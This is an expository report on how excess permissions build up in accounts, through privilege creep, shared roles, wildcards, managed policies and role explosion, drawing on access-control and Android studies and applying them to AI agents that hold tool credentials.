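# How pooled permissions grow, and what that means for AI agents that do many tasks

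## Permissions, roles and two sources of excess

Access control determines which people and programs may perform which operations on a computer system. Its basic unit is the permission, the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading a given database or deleting a given file. A large organisation has too many permissions to grant one by one, so it bundles them, and a single bundle usually serves several tasks. A person or program using the bundle for one task therefore holds permissions that the task does not need. These excess permissions do no harm in normal use, but if someone steals the account that holds them, gives a misleading instruction to the program that uses it, or makes a mistake, the damage can extend to everything the account can reach.

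Excess permissions have two causes. First, administrators grant permissions and fail to remove them when the work ends, which is called privilege creep. Second, a shared bundle has to cover every task that depends on it, so each task runs with permissions that only other tasks need, even when administrators remove every leftover permission. Usage logs can reveal leftover permissions because nobody uses them, but they don't reveal the excess from sharing, since at least one task uses each permission in the bundle.

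### The access matrix

People usually picture permissions as a table. In Lampson's *Protection* (1971), each row is a "domain", meaning anything that can act on the system, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object that needs protecting. Each cell lists what that domain may do to that object. In Lampson's small example, the first domain owns a file, can read and write it, and has given read access to two other domains. Lampson also remarked that the reasons for protecting users from one another's errors and malice are just as strong for programs.

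Most cells in a real table are empty, so systems store it in pieces. Some keep each row with the actor, as a list of the things that actor can reach, and others keep each column with the object, as an access control list of who may use it. Excess is a property of rows, so access control lists make it hard to find. An administrator can easily see who may open one file, but has to search the whole system to find everything one account can do. In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) noted that Unix groups have the same problem, since listing a group's members is easy but listing its permissions generally requires going through the entire file tree.

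### Least privilege

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the rule for how many permissions a row should contain. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, and if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. In one of their examples, an airline reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list. The airline might withhold that last permission from reservation agents so that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management.

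The meaning of least privilege depends on whether a "job" is an occupation or a single piece of work. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) uses the occupational sense, in which a user is confined to the minimum set of privileges that the user's job requires. The security control catalogue of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ties the principle to what is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks", in the plural. A pharmacist who holds all the permissions needed for the week at once complies on this reading, but holds far more than necessary if the job is the prescription now on the counter. Only this stricter reading counts the extra permissions that come from sharing as excess, so this report uses least privilege in the strict sense: a user or program should hold only the permissions its present job requires.

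### Why organisations settled for roles

A hospital could not apply the strict reading by hand, because an administrator would have to grant permissions as each task began and withdraw them as it ended, for every member of staff. Saltzer and Schroeder already regarded changes of authorisation as a severe complication. If an owner withdraws access to a file while a colleague is using it, the colleague's work may fail, but if the owner lets the colleague finish, sensitive data may stay exposed. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, observed that permissions are switched on too early or too late and probably stay on long after the task has finished. To prevent this, an administrator would have to follow the progress of every running workflow, "an error-prone and impossible task". They proposed automating the work, so that an approval, such as a clerk's signature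 on a sales order, would switch on the permissions that follow from it, each with a limit on how many times it could be used. This works where somebody has modelled the workflow and its approvals beforehand.

Most organisations adopted role-based access control. A role is a named set of permissions that normally matches a job title or function. Administrators assign permissions and users to roles, and users get permissions only through their roles. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's hospital example, the doctor role includes prescribing medication, while the pharmacist role includes dispensing it but not prescribing it. They reduced the scheme to three rules: a user must have an active role before doing anything, the user must be authorised for that role, and the role must include the operation. Sandhu and colleagues let a user activate several roles in one session, which gives the user the union of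 those roles' permissions.

Suppose 200 nurses need the same 50 permissions. Granting them directly takes 10,000 entries, while a nurse role takes 250, one for each nurse and one for each permission. If a new record system adds five permissions, the role needs five new entries instead of 1,000. When staff join, transfer or leave, an administrator only has to change their role memberships, which is why Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought roles "the only logical choice" for an organisation with high staff turnover. Sandhu and colleagues, drawing on a NIST study of 28 organisations, added that a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership, and that assigning people to roles takes less technical skill than deciding what a role should contain.

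The drawback is that a role grants permissions by occupation, whatever the task. Sandhu and colleagues let users keep a powerful role switched off until a task requires it, but their base model leaves that decision to the user. They also acknowledged that a security officer can configure roles in ways that violate least privilege. Another remedy is to define narrower roles, but this can lead to role explosion, in which there are more roles than anyone can review. *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control* attributes over-granting in less precisely controlled systems to the difficulty of tailoring access within a job category, and offers roles as the solution. This seems too hopeful, because a role is itself a job category and the same difficulty recurs within it.

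### AI agents as holders of permissions

Sandhu and colleagues observed in 1996 that the "user" in their model could be an intelligent autonomous agent, but set the possibility aside for simplicity. Such users are now common. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. A tool may be a database query, a command on a computer or a function that sends email. The model produces a structured request, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result to the model, which decides what to do next. The tool reaches the protected resource with a credential, such as an access token, which carries permissions much as an employee's login does.

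Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to link AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Developers now download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent can therefore gain a new tool, and whatever permissions come with it, with very little effort from anyone.

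In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. The assistant uses an older type of token that covers every repository its user can access, which gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools on that repository. A narrower token would be enough for that request, but the next may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern a different repository. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a single permission set that covers every task an agent supports will often exceed what any particular task requires.

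### Splitting the excess in two

Set notation can separate the two causes exactly. Let N(t) be the set of permissions that task t needs. Let U be the set of permissions that at least one current task needs, which is the union of N(t) over all current tasks. Let G be the set of permissions granted to the account. For an agent, G should cover its affordances, meaning everything it can actually do, including through credentials that its tools hold on its behalf. A − B means the members of A that are not in B.

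While task t is running, the excess is G − N(t). Suppose that U lies inside G, so that no current task lacks anything it needs. Then

G − N(t) = (U − N(t)) ∪ (G − U),

and the two parts on the right have no member in common. To see why, take any permission that the account holds and task t does not need. Either some other current task needs it, which puts it in U − N(t), or no current task does, which puts it in G − U. It cannot be in both, because the members of the first set all lie inside U and those of the second all lie outside. The sizes therefore add up: |G| − |N(t)| = (|U| − |N(t)|) + (|G| − |U|).

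The set U − N(t) is the excess from pooling, and G − U is the excess from accumulation. A perfect clean-up removes every permission that no current task needs, which shrinks G to U and eliminates the excess from accumulation. It does not change the excess from pooling. Removing any more permissions from the shared set would break some task, so the only way to reduce the excess from pooling is to give different tasks different permissions.

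For example, a small software firm might have an agent that does three tasks under one account. It summarises issues, which requires reading the issues and comments in the firm's repository. It repairs failed builds, which requires reading issues, code and build logs, and writing code. It drafts release notes, which requires reading issues and code, and writing to the public website. U therefore has six members: read issues, read comments, read code, write code, read build logs and write to the website. The account also holds three permissions that no current task needs. It can write to the repository of an abandoned product. It can change the settings of the main repository, a permission somebody granted during installation. It can also read the customer database, for a report the firm no longer produces. G therefore has nine members.

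| Task in progress | Permissions needed | Excess from pooling | Excess from accumulation | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise issues | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Repair a build | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Draft release notes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Even after every unused permission has been removed, the agent still has four permissions that it doesn't need when summarising issues, including the ability to change the firm's code and its public website. An auditor who looked only for unused permissions would find nothing wrong with the account.

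Some permissions are more serious than others, but a simple count treats them all the same. Parkinson and colleagues suggest one possible scale, with a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Any such weighting leaves the excess divided into the same two parts, since they never overlap, but can change their relative size. By simple count, more of the summary's excess came from pooling than from accumulation. On the weighted scale, pooling contributes 8 and accumulation 13, of which 9 comes from the forgotten right to change settings. Measurements that report only the number of unused permissions can therefore mislead.

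The split between pooling and accumulation also changes when the agent's tasks change, even if nobody changes the account's permissions. If the firm stops producing release notes, no remaining task needs to write to the website, so that permission moves from pooling to accumulation. The summary task still has seven excess permissions, but three now come from pooling and four from accumulation. If the firm instead keeps the release notes and also asks the agent to answer customers' questions, which requires reading the customer database, that permission moves from accumulation to pooling. The account then looks cleaner in an audit, although the summary task runs with as many excess permissions as before. Any figure for pooling or accumulation therefore depends on which tasks count as current, and over what period.

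With agents, N(t) is uncertain. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the authority a task requires may change as the work uncovers new subgoals. For example, an agent repairing a build may discover halfway through that the fault lies in another repository. Permissions fixed in advance can therefore include one the task doesn't need (over-granting) or leave out one it does (under-granting). Sharing one broad set of permissions guards against under-granting, which is a large part of its appeal.

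The pooling term can grow most for a general-purpose agent, because each new kind of task can enlarge U while any one task still needs few permissions. If the agent serves many users under one identity, U covers all their tasks, and one person's request may run with permissions that only a colleague should have. The agent could then become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do something for a requester that the requester isn't allowed to do. The question is whether G for such an agent does come to include everything that any of its users may do and, if so, whether a system can cut G down to N(t) at the start of each task without under-granting so often that the agent stops being useful.

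## Why permissions accumulate in one account

Permissions accumulate because administrators hear about missing access but not about excess access. When an accountant can't open a folder needed for work, the accountant complains and an administrator grants access. But nobody complains if the accountant can also open a folder the job no longer requires, because nothing fails, and the administrator has no reason to look at the account. Even if administrators granted too much access exactly as often as too little, they would correct only the shortages, so the account's permissions would grow.

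*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) similarly explains that privilege creep happens because administrators find it easier to grant new permissions than to revoke old ones, especially while people's responsibilities are changing. One of its examples is a breach at Microsoft that began with an old test account. The account wasn't used in production, but it had accumulated elevated permissions, which the attacker used to create malicious applications and extend the intrusion.

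Removing a permission is harder than granting one, partly because it takes more knowledge. An administrator can justify granting a permission by knowing of one task that requires it, and the person asking can name that task. Before removing the permission, the administrator has to check every current task to confirm that none requires it.

Few organisations have anyone who could work out alone which permissions users need. Kern, Baumer and colleagues, in *Maintain High-Quality Access Control Policies*, interviewed access managers at a bank, a pharmaceutical company, an insurer, a retailer and a software firm, as well as two consultants who had worked on access management projects for about 60 companies. The central team usually understood the overall structure but not what a particular permission did inside an application. Application administrators and department heads knew this for their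 own areas. Some permissions had numbers for names, and some had no description. Sinclair and Smith, in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, drew on conversations with practitioners in finance, health care and other industries. One organisation told them that its users could not tell which of their own permissions they needed for their jobs.

Removing a permission that somebody still uses interrupts their work and quickly brings the administrator a complaint, whereas leaving a surplus permission in place carries a small risk of later harm. The managers who spoke to Kern and colleagues all put uninterrupted business first, and when in doubt their teams often preferred excess rights to stopping an employee from working.

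Sometimes this preference is sensible. Sinclair and Smith found several medical institutions that let every authenticated clinician see any patient's data, because a patient could die if a rule was too strict. A power-grid professional described a control room where anyone could do anything, since there would be no time to get authorisation in an emergency. Withholding too many permissions can also leave staff with more access than they need, because those who lack a permission may borrow a colleague's password. They can then do everything the colleague's account can do, and the organisation can't easily audit or withdraw that access.

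### Job changes, temporary access and templates

A person who changes jobs needs new permissions on the first day and asks for them. Removing the old ones is less urgent, and there is often a good reason to keep them for a while. One of the managers interviewed by Kern and colleagues explained that people who move to another department often keep doing tasks for the old one during a transition period, so the firm waits before removing even permissions it knows are outdated. During the transition, the old permissions are still in use and belong to U. They become surplus when the last of the old tasks ends, but nobody tells the administrator, who by then has moved on to other requests.

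After someone changes jobs several times within an organisation, their account can hold nearly all the permissions from every job they have had. Permissions that were harmless in separate jobs can be dangerous in combination. For example, someone who now pays invoices but can still approve new suppliers from an earlier job could invent a supplier and pay it. The organisation may have split those tasks between two people precisely to prevent this.

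Temporary access accumulates in a similar way. A contractor needs access to a database for a month, or an engineer needs administrative rights to fix an outage. Unless the grant has an expiry date, somebody has to remember to withdraw it, and the person who benefits has no reason to remind them. Sinclair and Smith reported that organisations found rules for delegation and temporary access even harder to define than rules for ordinary grants, although some of these arrangements were vital. Hospitals, for instance, rely on "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician override the normal limits in an emergency.

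Granting permissions only when they are needed doesn't stop them from accumulating if nobody revokes them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CreepScope* by simulating 12 AI agent workflows in which each step needed one permission. In one version, the agent received all the task's permissions at the start. In the other, it received each permission when first needed. Neither version revoked any permissions. The second version avoided exposure before first use, but exposure after last use was the same in both. It averaged 13 per workflow, counting each permission once for every step that remained after its last use.

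An account can also start with more permissions than its user needs. The quickest way to set up a new employee's account is to copy a colleague's or apply a standard template. The copy includes whatever permissions the colleague has accumulated. A template has to cover the needs of everyone likely to use it, so most people who use it get some permissions they don't need. Cloud platforms offer templates called managed policies, which bundle the permissions for common uses. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, warns that its managed policies may grant more than a particular customer needs, because AWS writes them for all its customers.

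Evidence from one large organisation suggests that tailored accounts are rare, at least for programs. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) took repeated snapshots of the program accounts in one customer's separate space, or tenant, on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Of the accounts outside the original population, 98.8% had a permission profile that matched an existing one when they first appeared. Parisel compared roles and the level at which they applied but did not distinguish between subscriptions, so two accounts with the same profile could still reach different data. Still, we would expect this figure if administrators nearly always reused an existing pattern, along with any surplus permissions in it.

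### Why reviews approve nearly everything

Organisations try to catch leftover permissions through access reviews. The manager or application owner responsible for a set of accounts periodically receives a list of who holds which permissions, for example once a year, and confirms or rejects each entry. All five companies in Kern and colleagues' interviews held such reviews, often because regulations or customers required them. Several interviewees said that reviewers regarded the task as "penalty work" and that nobody could enforce it without outside pressure. In the worst case, reviewers blindly confirmed every entry.

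The length of the lists helps explain this. Kern and colleagues also examined the access data of a large financial company, where 7,344 users had 3,666,181 permission assignments, or about 500 each. A manager with ten staff would have about 5,000 to consider, or about 3,400 after removing duplicates. Few managers could say what all of those permissions do. As Sinclair and Smith observed, supervising someone on a project does not enable a manager to identify the permissions the project requires.

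The imbalance between the two mistakes also affects the reviewer. Confirming an unfamiliar entry causes no immediate problem, while rejecting it may stop a colleague's work, so an unsure reviewer will tend to confirm. The entry will then reach the next review with one more approval, which makes it look more legitimate. Phone users and people who approve an AI agent's requests are similarly tempted to say yes. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (Taylor and Martinovic, 2016) cites an experiment in which 40.4% of users accepted intrusive and unnecessary permission requests, even though the requests appeared while they were using the app.

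### Growth without any new grant

An account can gain permissions even when its administrators change nothing. The simplest way is through a wildcard, a rule that grants every operation whose name fits a pattern. On AWS, the rule `s3:*` covers every operation of S3, Amazon's file storage service. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) counts 106 such operations. If AWS adds another, every account with that rule can use it immediately. A narrower pattern such as `dynamodb:Get*`, which covers a database service's operations whose names begin with "Get", can widen in the same way.

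Wildcards can also describe resources. A rule that covers every file store in a company expands whenever a colleague creates a new store. The administrator who wrote the rule may have checked every existing store and found nothing sensitive, but the rule also covers the payroll archive that somebody sets up two years later.

Android had a related mechanism at the time of Taylor and Martinovic's study. It sorted permissions into groups, and once a user had accepted one permission in a group, Android automatically granted any others that the app later requested from that group. An app with permission to write to the calendar could therefore gain permission to read it without the user approving it.

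AWS managed policies also change without any action by the customer, though more visibly. Customers can't edit these policies, and when AWS updates one, the change affects every user, group and role it is attached to. AWS is most likely to update a policy when it launches a new service or adds operations to an existing one.

The provider faces the same imbalance as an administrator. According to AWS, adding a permission to an existing policy disrupts nothing, while removing one could break any account or application that depends on it. When a change might break something, AWS creates a new policy and marks the old one as deprecated. Existing accounts therefore gain permissions automatically but lose them only if the customer switches to the new policy.

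This mechanism spread a mistake in December 2021. AWS's support systems use a managed policy called AWSSupportServiceRolePolicy in customers' accounts. According to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, the policy is meant to give access only to metadata, which is information about a customer's resources but not their contents. At 23:48 UTC on December 21, the policy began to include `s3:GetObject`, the permission to read the contents of stored files. AWS had reversed the change by 08:23 the next morning, about eight and a half hours later.

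AWS (2021) stated that nobody had used the permission or could have used it. Only a small, tightly controlled set of support systems could take on the role, and those systems had no function for reading stored files. By this account, the policy's permissions grew but what the systems could do stayed the same. Customers had to rely on AWS's statement about the systems, since the policy showed only the new permission. AWS also promised additional safeguards against granting access to data through the support policy. The policy has continued to change as AWS has added services. AWS recorded an update in December 2025 that covered at least a dozen services, including two newer forms of S3.

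Excess can grow even when the account's permissions stay the same. Providers sometimes divide a broad permission into narrower ones. If an account held the broad permission because nothing narrower existed, the change makes N(t) smaller while G stays the same, so the account now holds more than it needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta note that customers often neglect to update their policies when this happens, because the work is laborious.

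### A simple model of the unused stock

A small model, offered purely as an illustration, can show how leftovers and reviews interact. Let S be the size of G − U, the number of permissions in an account that no current task needs. Each quarter, a more permissions fall out of use, and a review removes a share r of the unused stock that existed when the quarter began. The stock at the end of the quarter is then

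S(n + 1) = (1 − r) S(n) + a.

The stock stops changing when the review removes as many permissions as fall out of use, so that rS = a. It therefore tends to a/r. If the account starts with no unused permissions, and r is greater than zero, the stock after n quarters is

S(n) = (a/r)(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ).

The table takes a = 5, so five permissions fall out of use every quarter.

| Share removed at each review | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Long-run level |
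|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 | Grows without limit |
| r = 0.1 | 17 | 36 | 44 | 50 |
| r = 0.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

After one year, a quarterly review that removes a tenth of unused permissions (r = 0.1) leaves the account with 17 of them, only slightly fewer than the 20 it would have without reviews. The difference grows later because even a weak review limits how many unused permissions can accumulate. At r = 0.1 that limit is still high, since an unused permission remains for an average of ten quarters, compared with two at r = 0.5.

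A one-time clean-up has only a temporary effect unless it also changes a or r. Suppose the account has settled at 50 unused permissions with r = 0.1, and the firm removes them all. If the quarterly reviews then continue as before, the stock passes 25 again in the seventh quarter. Setting expiry dates on temporary grants would reduce a, and automatically removing permissions that are unused according to the logs would raise r.

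The model's main weakness is that it gives every leftover the same chance of removal, although reviewers will recognise some far more easily than others. If one of the five new leftovers each quarter has a name so obscure that no reviewer dares to reject it, the stock grows without limit by at least one permission per quarter, however well the reviews deal with the other four. The number of new leftovers per quarter, a, is also unlikely to stay constant, since a wildcard can add many unused permissions in a day.

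### What happened to Android apps

App stores hold some of the largest records of how permissions change over time, because each version of an app comes with a list of the permissions it requests. Android also runs each app under its own user ID, so an app's list resembles the permissions of an account.

Taylor and Martinovic tracked about 1.6 million apps in the Google Play Store, the official Android store, using seven snapshots from October 2014 to June 2016. The first two snapshots were five months apart, and the rest followed at three-month intervals. They counted only what Android calls dangerous permissions, which protect sensitive data such as the user's location, contacts and messages.

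Between one snapshot and the next, 86% of apps received no update. Among updated apps, an average of 78.9% kept the same permissions, 13.2% added at least one, and 7.9% removed at least one. Additions were about 1.7 times as common as removals. Roughly 25,000 apps added at least one permission each quarter, which was less than 2% of the store.

The averages therefore rose very little over 20 months. Taylor and Martinovic calculated them for apps that were present in every snapshot, including those that were never updated. Apps with more than a million downloads went from an average of 5.1 dangerous permissions to 5.5, those with between a thousand and a million went from 2.44 to 2.54, and the least downloaded went from 3.47 to 3.50.

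Popular apps and free apps were more likely than others to add permissions. In a random sample, 18% of apps with more than a million downloads had added permissions, compared with under 5% of the others, although the popular group had only 202 apps. In a second comparison, 4.8% of free apps had added permissions, compared with 2.1% of paid apps. Taylor and Martinovic suspected that advertising explained the difference between free and paid apps. Free apps often include code from advertising companies, which runs with all the app's permissions. The app and its advertising code therefore pool their permissions, and a permission added for either one is available to both.

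Some of the changes look like mistakes that developers later corrected. The permission to write to the calendar was the most frequently added and the most frequently removed. In 7,574 cases, an app gained it and then lost it within the study period. Taylor and Martinovic thought it unlikely that developers were adding and dropping features so quickly, and inferred that many were unsure which permissions their apps needed.

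All these figures count the permissions that apps requested, whether or not they needed them. An app that adds a camera feature and requests camera access, for example, has gained a permission it needs. The study shows that permission lists tend to lengthen, but it doesn't measure how much of the growth was surplus. The name "permission creep" suggests surplus that these counts can't confirm.

*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, by Wei, Gomez and colleagues, measured apps' need for permissions and tracked 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions. Each app's history covered at least three years between 2009 and 2012. Developers added permissions nearly five times as often as they deleted them, with 857 additions and 183 deletions. Changes to Android itself explained only 19 of these 1,040 events, so the growth came almost entirely from the apps' developers.

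To find surplus permissions, Wei and colleagues ran every version through Stowaway, a program that compares the permissions an app requests with those its code uses. They found that 19.6% of the apps became overprivileged as they added permissions, and another 25.2% were overprivileged from the start and stayed that way. A further 11.6% went from having surplus permissions to having none. Almost half the apps thus ended with a surplus, and overly broad initial grants accounted for more of these apps than creep did.

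The ratio of five to one here is compatible with the 1.7 to one in the larger study. Wei and colleagues chose popular apps with new versions every year, and Taylor and Martinovic found that popular apps were especially likely to add permissions. Wei and colleagues also counted individual changes to all kinds of permission, while Taylor and Martinovic counted apps and considered only dangerous permissions. Taylor and Martinovic's figures are the better guide to the whole store, and those of Wei and colleagues are the better guide to widely used apps under active development.

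More recent data are harder to interpret. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps*, Alkinoon, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied 5,028 apps from 2019 to 2023. They concluded that harmless apps were requesting more permissions over time and malicious ones fewer. However, the sample contained different apps each year, and the number of apps varied. Dividing their permission totals by the number of harmless apps gives about 8.5 permissions per app in 2019, 13.5 in 2020, 13.3 in 2021, 13.4 in 2022 and 12.5 in 2023. The average rose sharply once, stayed nearly level, then fell slightly, and changes in which apps were sampled could have caused either the rise or the fall.

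The apparent decline among malicious apps has a similar problem. Requests for precise location fell from 101 in 2019 to 31 in 2023, but the number of malicious apps whose permissions Alkinoon and colleagues could extract also fell, from 110 to 33. The share requesting precise location was therefore 92% in 2019 and 94% in 2023. These data are little help in determining whether an individual app gains or loses permissions as it ages.

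### What happened inside organisations

The evidence about employees' accounts is much thinner, partly because, as Sinclair and Smith found, firms will share anecdotes but are reluctant to provide hard data that might damage their reputations. Their contacts told them that over-granting was common, that roles drifted from their original definitions, and that in some companies nobody knew who had access to what. These anecdotes are good evidence that the problems exist and that practitioners recognise the causes, but they can't establish how fast permissions accumulate or in what proportion of organisations. The interviews by Kern and colleagues have the same limitation. Three of the four researchers also worked for Nexis, an access-management company, which has an interest in the problem being serious.

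Very few studies follow the same accounts over time. Taylor and Martinovic did so for apps, as did Wei and colleagues, and Parisel did so for program accounts in a single company's cloud. None followed employees through job changes, the standard explanation for privilege creep. That explanation rests on testimony, though it is plausible and practitioners often repeat it.

Parisel looked at the order in which program accounts moved between permission profiles. Some moved up and down by the same steps, a pattern Parisel calls an oscillator. Others followed a "ratchet", in which at least one step has no direct reverse. For example, an account might go straight from Reader, which can only view resources, to Owner, which has full control, but return only through the intermediate role of Contributor. Ratchets recurred across 18 observation windows, and those Parisel detected early remained stable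 later, with no false positives.

Despite its name, a ratchet does not require permanent growth. As in an oscillator, the account can always return to its earlier profile by some route. The finding supports the narrower conclusion that a single day's audit can mislead. An account that is a Reader on that day may regularly become an Owner, and Parisel argues that its risk should reflect the highest level in its cycle.

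Individual apps and accounts do sometimes lose permissions. Developers removed surplus permissions from about one in nine of the apps that Wei and colleagues followed. Facebook's app added many dangerous permissions early on and later dropped a large number of them. The oscillating accounts in Azure both gained and lost permissions. But none of the studies that followed the same apps or accounts reports a sustained fall in the average across a whole population.

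Kern and colleagues set out to simplify the access rules at a financial company. They began by deleting 590 of its 2,385 business roles, which had no users or no permissions. These roles were left over from earlier changes, and their number surprised the researchers. They then revoked assignments that duplicated access a user already had through a business role. Total assignments fell from 3,666,181 to 3,412,097, a reduction of 7%.

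However, the clean-up removed only duplicate assignments. The number of non-redundant assignments was 2,531,585 both before and after, so the company's staff kept exactly the same access. The simpler records may help later reviewers. To reduce access, Kern and colleagues would have needed either the people who understood the permissions or logs of which ones the staff used, and the company provided neither.

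## Role explosion and the cost of merging roles

A role explosion happens when roles multiply until nobody can understand or review them. Roles save less work as their number approaches the number of users. Even after Kern and colleagues' clean-up, the financial company had 1,795 business roles for 7,344 users, or about one role for every four users.

Most of the growth comes from exceptions. *Role-Based Access Control in Retrospect* (Franqueira and Wieringa, 2012) gives examples from banks and hospitals. If a bank allows tellers on probation to do less than other tellers, it needs a second teller role. If tellers' permissions also differ between branches, both roles must be split again. Doctors may all do the same things with patient records, but each should open only their own patients' records, which can require a separate role for every doctor. New projects and clients also add roles,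 because each brings files that only some of the staff should see. In the standard model, people get permissions only through roles, so even an exception for one person needs its own role.

These roles tend to become permanent, as leftover permissions do, and careless administration adds more. Open Measure's *Role Explosion*, an entry in a dictionary of identity management, lists duplicate and obsolete roles among the causes. In its invented example, an administrator creates every role a business manager asks for, and six months later a new manager finds the roles so messy that she starts over.

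### How combinations multiply

Suppose a person's permissions depend on department, region and clearance level. With 12 departments, 8 regions and 3 levels, there are 12 × 8 × 3 = 288 combinations, and each may need its own role. If the firm also distinguishes employees from contractors, the number doubles to 576. Every further yes-or-no condition doubles it, so n independent yes-or-no conditions can produce up to 2ⁿ roles. Ten conditions can produce 1,024, and twenty can produce more than a million.

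Real organisations stay well below these limits, because many combinations apply to nobody and others need identical permissions. Dresdner Bank, a large European bank, had 65 official positions and 368 job functions, which allow 23,920 combinations. It used about 1,300 of them, or 5%, according to a 2001 study by Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, described in Elliott's doctoral thesis *ORGODEX* (2018).

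### Counts from real organisations

Elliott proposes two symptoms of role explosion. The first is that an application has nearly as many roles as users, or more. The second is that employees need several applications, each with its own set of roles. One administration officer in the Canadian government needed seven applications and held 13 roles across them.

| System | Roles | Users | Roles per 100 users |
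|---|---|---|---|
| Dresdner Bank, 2001 study | about 1,300 | 40,000 | 3 |
| Financial company in Kern and colleagues' study, before the clean-up | 2,385 | 7,344 | 32 |
| Canadian government application, 2005 | 348 | 271 | 128 |
| The same application, 2008 | 563 | 379 | 149 |
| University, 2015 | 558 | 351 | 159 |

In the government application, the number of roles rose by 62% in three years, while the number of users rose by 40%. Elliott and Knight (2010) noted in *Role Explosion* that a small central team often has to administer all of this.

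Elliott presents the government and university figures to challenge the common belief that users far outnumber roles. The figures show that roles can outnumber users, but not that they usually do. The counts also measure different things. A role at Dresdner Bank combined a position with a job function, so it covered most of what a person did. Many of the university's roles cover a single piece of functionality, and some people there hold more than a hundred. Elliott therefore does not treat a high ratio of roles to users as bad design in itself. This seems right, since 500 small roles with clear names may be easier to review than 50 large ones that nobody can describe.

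A low role count can be misleading too. *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010), a study for NIST, found through interviews that even the most exhaustive projects left some permissions outside roles, and that some projects had failed because they tried to include everything. Organisations handle the remaining permissions by other means, such as access control lists, so they may have few roles but many individual exceptions.

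### What merging costs

Merging similar roles reduces role explosion but brings back excess permissions. For example, three people might have different jobs and one role each. The first job needs permissions {a, b, c, d}, the second {a, b, e, f} and the third {a, b, g, h}.

With three roles, everyone has exactly the right permissions, so the total excess is 0. With two roles, the firm has to merge two of the jobs. If it merges the first two, the new role contains {a, b, c, d, e, f}. Its two holders each have two permissions too many, so the total excess is 4. Merging any other pair gives the same total. With one role, all three people hold all eight permissions but need only four each, so the total excess is 12.

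In general, if a merged role contains the set U, and job i has nᵢ people who each need the set Nᵢ, then

total excess = Σ nᵢ(|U| − |Nᵢ|).

Removing the first role in the example added 4 excess permissions, and removing the second added 8. In larger cases, the number added keeps rising as more roles are removed. The next table uses twelve jobs that follow the same pattern. Each job has one person, two permissions common to all the jobs and two of its own.

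| Roles | Jobs per role | Excess per person | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 72 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 |
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 264 |

Going from twelve roles to six adds 4 excess permissions for each role removed, while going from two roles to one adds 144. An organisation with too many roles can therefore often remove some of them while adding few excess permissions, but the last few mergers add far more.

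The number of people in each job also matters. If the first of the three original jobs had 100 people and the others had one each, merging the two small jobs would still create only 4 excess permissions. Merging the large job with a small one would create 202, because 100 people would gain two permissions they don't need so that one colleague could share their role. Yet when one person needs an extra permission, the easiest option for an administrator is often to add it to a popular role. Role mining studies algorithms for finding the best set of mergers in a large organisation. The same arithmetic applies when a firm decides how many AI agents to divide its tasks among.

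Precise roles are also expensive. O'Connor and Loomis estimated that organisations with more than 500 employees spent an average of $241 per employee to introduce roles. About $202 of this was staff time, mostly for designing the roles and matching them to people and permissions. They concluded that strict least privilege may cost too much in practice, in which case an organisation has to choose between giving some people too many permissions and giving them too few. Franqueira and Wieringa describe this choice for staff of outside firms, whose duties the organisation often can't see. The organisation can either create roles for them almost one by one or fit them into average roles that may grant more than they need.

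Merging roles can confuse reviewers even when it gives no one permissions they don't need. O'Connor and Loomis point out that a clerk and a loan officer may need exactly the same permissions, but if they share a role called "Loan Officer", a reviewer will wonder why a clerk has it.

### Creep at either end

Role explosion and over-broad roles are opposite ends of one trade-off. If the set of jobs is fixed and each person has one role, merging roles can't reduce the excess permissions that pooling creates, and will usually increase them. Privilege creep is a separate process that can occur at either end.

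Suppose the firm keeps its three precise roles and the person in the first job moves to the second. If nobody withdraws the old role, that person now holds {a, b, c, d, e, f}, the same six permissions as under the merged role. An administrator can fix this by withdrawing the old role, which removes c and d without harming anyone. Under the merged role, the person in the second job also has c and d and never uses them, but the administrator can't delete them from the role because whoever has the first job still needs them.

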